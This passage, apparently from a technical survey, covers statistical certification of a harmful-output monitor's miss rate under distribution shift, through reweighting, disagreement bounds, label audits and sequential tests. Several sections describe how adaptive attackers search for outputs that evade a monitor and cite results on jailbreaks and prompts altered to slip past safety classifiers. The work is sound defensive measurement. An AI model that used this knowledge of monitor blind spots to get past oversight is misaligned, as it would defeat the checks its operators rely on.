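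The certificate was correct for P, and a lower FNR would only have made the search longer. At an FNR of 0.1%, the search would take 1,000 attempts on average. The operator also has no fixed Q to sample from, because the person's choices depend on the monitor's verdicts. If the operator retrains the monitor on last month's successful attacks, the person starts searching again against the new monitor, and a certificate based on the old attacks does not cover the new ones.

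A distributionally robust certificate holds even if someone chose Q with full knowledge of the monitor, as long as Q stays within the radius, but nothing forces an attacker to stay within it. The operator can sometimes justify a different limit, on the share of harmful outputs that come from people who adapt to the monitor. If that share is at most a, and the other harmful outputs still follow P₊, the overall FNR is at most (1 − a) · FNR + a. With an FNR of 2% and a share of 5%, that is 6.9%. This bound depends on the assumed share, and it doesn't limit how often those people evade the monitor.

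Gokavarapu and colleagues point out that a search that finds no way past the monitor does not prove that none exists, just as a benchmark without failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. An attacker who learns from each attempt may succeed much sooner than a random search would. Kramár and colleagues report that their improved probes did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

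## What can unlabelled or newly labelled deployment data certify?

Instead of assuming a limit on the shift, an operator can look at the deployment data. Outputs are plentiful there, but labels are scarce.

Without a further assumption, the outputs alone put no useful upper limit on the false-negative rate (FNR). Suppose next month's log again holds a million outputs, and reviewers confirm that 980 of the 10,000 flagged ones are harmful. If 20 of the unflagged outputs are harmful, the FNR is 2%. But 1,000 unflagged outputs in the same log could count as harmful, perhaps because the policy has changed, and the FNR would then be 50.5%. Without labels on the unflagged outputs, the operator would compute the same limit in both cases, so it must be at least 50.5% to be correct in both.

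Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for prediction sets. A prediction set lists every label that a classifier considers plausible, and the goal is for it to contain the true label for, say, 90% of the examples in each class. Always listing every label would meet this goal but be useless, so the sets also need to be small. They construct two deployment distributions with the same inputs, where some inputs belong to a given class in only one of them. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, a rule that reaches 90% in both must return needlessly large sets in the distribution where those inputs don't belong to the class.

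The proof allows the labels to change in any way. Methods that need no new labels assume that the labels change only in certain ways, and their guarantees depend on that assumption.

### Reweighting old labels

Under covariate shift, old labels are still correct and only the mix of outputs is out of date. The operator can correct the mix by giving each old labelled positive a weight wᵢ, the density ratio of that output. The estimated FNR in deployment is

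Σ wᵢ · missᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where missᵢ is 1 if the monitor misses positive i and 0 otherwise. The ratio among the positives differs from the ratio among all outputs only by a constant factor, which cancels.

The earlier monitor misses 1% of harmful outputs in plain language and 40% of those in slang. If the share in slang rises from 5% to 50%, each old positive in slang gets a weight of 10 and each one in plain language gets 0.53. With 1,000 old positives, the weighted estimate of the miss rate is close to 20.5% on average. Its standard error is about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 1,000 fresh positives from deployment, because the 50 old positives in slang now determine most of the estimate.

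A certificate weakens more, because it depends on the largest weight. If the monitor misses none of 59 old positives and the weights can reach 10, the 95% upper limit on the FNR in deployment is about 50% instead of 5%.

These figures assume that the operator knows the ratios. In practice, they are often estimated by training a second classifier to tell old outputs from new ones. If the two samples are the same size and this classifier gives an output a probability r of being new, the estimated ratio is r/(1 − r). The limits above do not account for errors in this estimate.

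*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* shows how badly this step can fail. It tests two small fine-tuned classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two larger language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream starts with harmless prompts and then switches to mostly harmful ones, such as paraphrased requests or known jailbreaks. After the switch, the system reweights 300 old labelled examples and recomputes prediction sets that should contain the true label 90% of the time. The table shows how much coverage each classifier lost in the shift and how much reweighting restored, in percentage points.

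| Classifier | Paraphrases: lost | Paraphrases: restored | Jailbreaks: lost | Jailbreaks: restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 51.5 | 39.0 | 8.5 | 16.0 |
| Text-Moderation | 51.5 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.5 | 1.5 | 35.0 | 2.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 72.5 | 0.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 |

For every model except DeBERTa, the second classifier separated old examples from new ones perfectly. It gave every old example a near-zero probability of being new, so every estimated ratio was close to zero. The system raises any ratio below 0.1 to 0.1, which gave all 300 examples the same weight and left the old mix unchanged. The effective sample size was therefore 300, the maximum, so an operator who used it to check for uneven weights would have seen nothing wrong.

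The separation was easy because the classifiers represent each prompt by hundreds or thousands of numbers. Even when the researcher split data from a single source at random, a classifier trained to tell the two parts apart was 94% accurate on its training examples but little better than chance on new ones. Compressing the representation to 32 numbers raised coverage on the jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again. The researcher did not measure whether compression restores coverage on the other shifts.

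The test was also harder than one with pure covariate shift. All the old examples were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so the old examples gave no information about how the classifier scores harmful ones.

### A new base rate from old error rates

Under label shift, the FNR and the false-positive rate (FPR) stay the same, so an old certificate on the FNR remains valid. The operator only has to update the base rate and the figures that depend on it, such as precision. The test data supply the confusion matrix, which records how often each true class receives each verdict. If the monitor flags a share m of the deployment outputs, the new base rate is

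q = (m − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula with the monitor in place of a second judge. With several classes, the operator solves one linear equation for each verdict. If the example monitor flags 18,739 of next month's million outputs, the formula gives a base rate of 1.0%, up from 0.1%. Measuring the FPR on 10,000 harmless examples leaves a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points in q, which is acceptable for a base rate of 1% but as large as the original base rate.

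The formula can mislead if the harmful outputs themselves change. In the slang example, the FNR rises from 2.95% to 20.5%, so the monitor flags fewer harmful outputs. With the example monitor's FPR, the formula would give an 18% fall in harm even if the base rate stayed at 0.1%.

Han and colleagues find that calibrating each class separately on old data works well under pure label shift, but the results vary on real shifts. When they moved an action-recognition system to another data set with different sensors, coverage averaged about 50% and was about 0.1% for the worst class. An operator cannot tell in advance from the old data alone whether such a calibration will hold.

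### Bounds based on disagreement

Ben-David and colleagues took a more general approach, which allows both the inputs and the labels to change. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a later form of this kind of bound. For any classifier h and any class F of comparison classifiers,

err(h, Q) ≤ err(h, P) + disc(h) + λ

Here disc(h) is the largest increase, over all f in F, in how often h disagrees with f when the data change from P to Q. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of err(f, P) + err(f, Q) over all f in F.

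The proof compares h with the f that achieves λ. If h errs on a deployment example, either f errs on it too or h and f disagree. They disagree at most disc(h) more often under Q than under P, and under P they disagree only where at least one of them errs. Adding disc(h) to the error rates of h under P and of f under both P and Q gives the bound.

The operator can estimate disc(h) from unlabelled outputs, but estimating λ requires deployment labels. In the example with two identical logs, disc(h) is the same for both, so only λ can reflect the 980 extra misses. Those misses raise total error by only 0.098 percentage points, so even a tight bound on total error would constrain the FNR only weakly. Applying the bound to harmful outputs alone would require a sample of deployment positives, and identifying those also requires labels.

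Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace λ with an assumption about how bad the true labels can be. For two classifiers h and h′, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, h′) = Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_P[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]

If h′ always gave the correct label, Δ(h, h′) would be exactly the increase in the error of h. Nobody has such a classifier, so they train a critic that agrees with h on old data and disagrees with it on new data as much as possible. The critic is a linear classifier that takes the network's internal features or its output scores as input. They assume that the true labels produce no larger a discrepancy than this critic does. With n labelled test examples, N unlabelled deployment examples and probability at least 1 − δ,

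err(h, Q) ≤ êrr(h, S) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √((n + 4N) · ln(1/δ) / (2nN))

where Δ̂ is the discrepancy measured on examples that played no part in training the critic. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues allows for the worst pair of classifiers in a class. This one considers only the classifier in use and a single critic, which makes it tighter and easier to compute.

The assumption is plausible because nobody chose the true labels to make h fail. But it is less likely to hold if training has forced the network to represent old and new data similarly, because the critic then cannot achieve much disagreement. Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks. For networks trained without this constraint, the bound held in every case when the critic used the internal features, and in 98.9% of cases when the critic used the output scores. With the constraint, the figure for output scores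 fell to 75%.

Four earlier methods that estimate accuracy without labels gave an error estimate at least as high as the true error in only 10% to 29% of cases without the constraint. *ODD* (2025) also criticises such estimates because they often overestimate performance when the shift is large. But the more reliable bound is looser. On average, it was 14.9 points from the true error with output scores and 28.1 with internal features, compared with 6.7 to 10.9 for the earlier methods.

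With 2,000 labelled examples and 100,000 unlabelled outputs, the last term of the bound alone is 5.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, about six times the monitor's total error.

### Algorithms that may refuse

In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS), an algorithm receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. It either outputs a classifier with a guarantee or refuses. With high probability, it must satisfy two conditions:

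- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error under Q is at most λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error under P in the class and ε is a chosen tolerance.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, it accepts.

Computing disc(h) can be intractable even for simple classes, so the algorithms instead compare averages under P and Q, such as the average of h(x) times a product of a few input features. For some classes, every member lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on average under P. If the relevant averages match, h cannot disagree with any member of such a class much more often under Q than under P. If they don't match, the algorithms issue no certificate.

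*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks that predict a number. The running time is polynomial for a network with one hidden layer of smooth units and well-behaved, bounded training inputs. For deeper networks with more general units, the bound on running time is exponential, and its exponent doubles with each layer. The results require no assumptions about the deployment inputs, but some limit on the size of the deployment labels is provably necessary.

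Stavropoulos improves the guarantee for classification. With no shift, λ is twice opt, so the standard guarantee allows an accepted classifier an error of three times opt, or 3% if the best classifier in the class errs on 1% of examples. Stavropoulos removes the separate opt term by training a classifier whose disagreement with each member of the class is at most that member's own error, up to ε. This lowers the bound in the example from 3% to 2%.

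He also proves a lower bound on the running time for halfspaces, which divide a d-dimensional space with a flat boundary. If the training inputs follow a standard normal distribution, an algorithm that learns about the data only through averages needs time d^Ω(1/ε) to meet his stronger guarantee. The best known algorithms take about d^(1/ε²), ignoring logarithms in the exponent. He also shows that if m examples bring the Rademacher complexity of the class down to ε, then m times a polynomial in 1/ε is enough. This bound gives no useful guarantee for large networks, because they can match random signs on any sample of practical size.

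The impossibility result still applies when the algorithm can refuse inputs, because the guarantee contains λ. If next month's inputs have the same distribution as before, the algorithm has to accept them, however much the labels have changed.

An algorithm that may refuse a data set after any change in the inputs is also hard to use. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies versions that must accept shifts up to a size θ. The simplest version adds at least 2θ to the error bound and multiplies errors on the training distribution by up to 1/θ. For θ = 5%, it adds at least 10 percentage points and multiplies those errors by up to 20, although the paper's algorithm reduces the effect of training errors. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to turn an algorithm that refuses a whole data set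 into one that abstains on individual inputs, which an operator could send to a reviewer.

### Alarms without labels

An alarm is a more modest goal than a certificate. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose D3M, which tries to raise an alarm only when a shift makes a classifier less accurate. It works in three stages:

1. Train the classifier with a last layer that gives a probability distribution over its scores, so that one can draw many slightly different sets of predictions from it.
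2. Draw many batches from held-out data and record, for each batch, the highest rate at which any set of predictions disagrees with the classifier's usual ones.
3. In deployment, compute the same rate for a new batch and raise an alarm if it is above the 90th percentile of the recorded rates.

Without a shift, about 10% of batches cause a false alarm. The table shows the share of harmful shifts that the method and Detectron each detect with 10, 20 and 50 inputs. Detectron is an earlier method that needs the training data and further training in deployment.

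| Data | D3M, 10 | D3M, 20 | D3M, 50 | Detectron, 10 | Detectron, 20 | Detectron, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, new hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10.1 images | 40% | 45% | 74% | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tissue slides, new hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 96% |

D3M's results on the heart data varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at 50 inputs. Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a model that predicts deaths in hospital. The model lost little accuracy in the years after its training period, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on other age groups, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

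The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that errors have stayed low, since D3M missed a quarter of the harmful shifts on CIFAR-10.1 even with 50 images. It would be weaker still for the monitor, because at a base rate of 0.1%, only about 5% of batches of 50 outputs contain any harmful output.

The safety-classifier study used a simpler alarm that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with earlier ones. The alarm eventually went off in all 800 shifted streams, after about 40 prompts on average with the shorter window. The 13% of streams that did not count as detections either had an alarm before the shift or came with a false alarm on unshifted data. But the streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, a change that is easy to detect. On a more varied mix of harmless traffic, the false-alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibrating on that mix lowered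 it to 2.6%.

The alarm on DeBERTa's scores also failed in the case that matters most to the operator, when the stream contained harmful prompts altered to get past DeBERTa. It missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The exact rate means little with only 22 such prompts, but the problem is general, because a harmful output that the classifier misses gets a low score, just as a harmless one does.

Unlabelled data can give strict limits on quantities that don't involve labels. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023) uses the exact binomial bound to certify a lower limit on how often a network's confidence exceeds a threshold. If the share of inputs above the threshold in a later window falls below that limit, the inputs have probably changed, but the network's errors may or may not have increased.

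### The price of fresh labels

With labels from deployment, the exact binomial limit applies again, with Q in place of P, and requires no assumption about the shift. Han and colleagues calculate how many labels are needed for a guarantee that holds for each of K classes at once. Their audit applies the order-statistic threshold rule to each class with failure probability δ/(2K). For 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, it needs at least 74 labelled examples per class to set any useful threshold.

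A threshold can be valid but far too cautious. To place all K thresholds within ε of their ideal values, at a fixed confidence, an audit that decides in advance how many labels each class gets needs on the order of

K · ln K / ε²

labels, and no such audit can do better than this order in general. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many labels. The factor ln K is the price of getting every threshold right at the same time. Unlimited old labels and unlabelled deployment data do not change this rate. In their experiment with 60 actions, the audit's sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration at 79 labels per class, and 2.3 times as large at 149.

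Separate guarantees for each class are useful because a classifier can do well on average and still fail on one class. When Han and colleagues moved an image classifier from clip art to photographs, its prediction sets contained the true label 98.1% of the time on average, but only 19.2% of the time for the worst of 65 classes.

Certifying that the monitor's FNR is at most 5% for each of ten equally common kinds of harm would take at least 104 positives of each kind. Finding them by random sampling would take about 1.04 million labels, more than a month's log contains.

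### A small deployment audit

A more modest audit takes one random sample from the new log. The table gives 95% limits, assuming that the monitor errs on about 0.9% of the sample, as before, and misses none of the harmful outputs in it. The costs in the table are based on the crowd workers' price of 8.3 cents a label.

| Random labels | Cost | Harmful outputs, on average | Limit on total error | Limit on the FNR |
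|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $83 | 1 | 1.6% | 95% |
| 10,000 | $830 | 10 | 1.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | $2,490 | 30 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 59,000 | $4,900 | 59 | 1.0% | 5.0% |

The smallest audit is enough to certify total error, which is nearly all false alarms. Ten harmful outputs are too few to certify a low FNR, but they can reveal a very high one. If the FNR had risen to 50%, the monitor would catch all ten in only about 1 in 1,000 audits.

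Under label shift, the harmful outputs in the old test and the new audit come from the same distribution, so the operator can pool them. If the monitor caught all 59 positives in the old test and all ten in the new audit, the pooled sample has 69 positives and no misses, and the limit on the FNR falls to 4.2%.

If the harmful outputs may have changed, the pooled limit applies only to a weighted average of the old and new FNRs, in which the new FNR has a weight of 10/69. The new FNR could then be as high as 29%, slightly worse than the 26% limit from the ten new positives alone.

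An operator who checks for a change before pooling the data can still issue a false limit. Suppose the operator pools whenever the monitor catches all ten positives in the new sample. If the FNR in deployment is 5%, this happens 60% of the time, and each time the operator issues a false limit of 4.2%. Even at an FNR of 20%, it happens 11% of the time.

Old data can still reduce the need for new labels in other ways. If the operator knows that only one part of the traffic has changed, such as a newly supported language, the old certificate still covers the rest and only the new part needs fresh labels. The operator can also use old data freely to choose a monitor or a threshold, and keep the new labels for the certificate.

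### When labels keep arriving

Reviewers often label a few outputs every day, and the operator wants an up-to-date limit without waiting for a fixed sample size. Recomputing the exact binomial limit after every label is not safe, because each recomputation is another chance for the limit to be false. In the earlier example, extending a test after an unlucky miss raised the chance of a false pass from 5% to 7.5%.

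A sequential test allows any number of looks. To test whether the FNR is 5% or more, the operator starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets against that hypothesis. After each labelled positive, the capital is multiplied by

1 + b · (0.05 − Z)

where Z is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and b is the size of the bet. If the FNR really is at least 5%, this factor is at most 1 on average, whatever happened before. Ville's inequality then says that the capital has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. At δ = 0.05, the operator can stop as soon as the capital reaches 20 and certify an FNR below 5%.

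With the largest allowed bet, b = 1/0.95, this takes 59 catches in a row, the same as the fixed test, and a single miss reduces the capital to zero, where it stays. A smaller bet leaves some capital after a miss. With b = 12/19, which suits a monitor with an FNR of 2%, the test needs 97 positives if there are no misses, 127 with one miss and 158 with two. A monitor with that FNR eventually passes this test, after about 250 positives on average. The fixed test with 311 positives passes it 90% of the time.

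Running this test for every possible FNR at once produces a confidence sequence. After each label, the upper limit is the highest FNR that the tests have not yet rejected. With probability at least 1 − δ, every limit in the sequence is correct, so the operator can check the limit at any time and stop for any reason. This assumes that the FNR stays constant. If the FNR varies, passing the test shows only that it was below 5% at some point.

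Reversing the bet gives an alarm for a rising FNR. The factor becomes 1 + b · (Z − 0.05), so misses increase the capital. If the FNR never exceeds 5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, even if the mix of outputs keeps changing. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) use sequential tests to track the error of a deployed model. Nguyen and colleagues note that this approach needs the true labels, although they can arrive late.

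If the FNR is 20.5%, as in the slang example, and the operator has chosen the bet for that value, the alarm takes about 24 positives on average, or about 24,000 random labels at a base rate of 0.1%. It takes longer if the monitor worked well at first, because each positive it catches reduces the capital. After 100 positives at an FNR of 2%, the same rise would take about 120 more positives to detect. The operator can avoid this delay by starting a new test every month. To keep the probability of any false alarm in a year at 5%, each test gets a twelfth of δ, and a test that starts when the FNR rises then needs about 41 positives.

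The safety-classifier study starts a new test on the classifier's scores at every step and keeps 50 running at once. It divides its false-alarm allowance among those 50, so the allowance covers at most 50 steps. Over a longer period, more than 50 tests can raise a false alarm, and the allowance would have to cover them all. Even so, in 200 simulated streams per classifier with no shift, the false-alarm rate was at most 1%.
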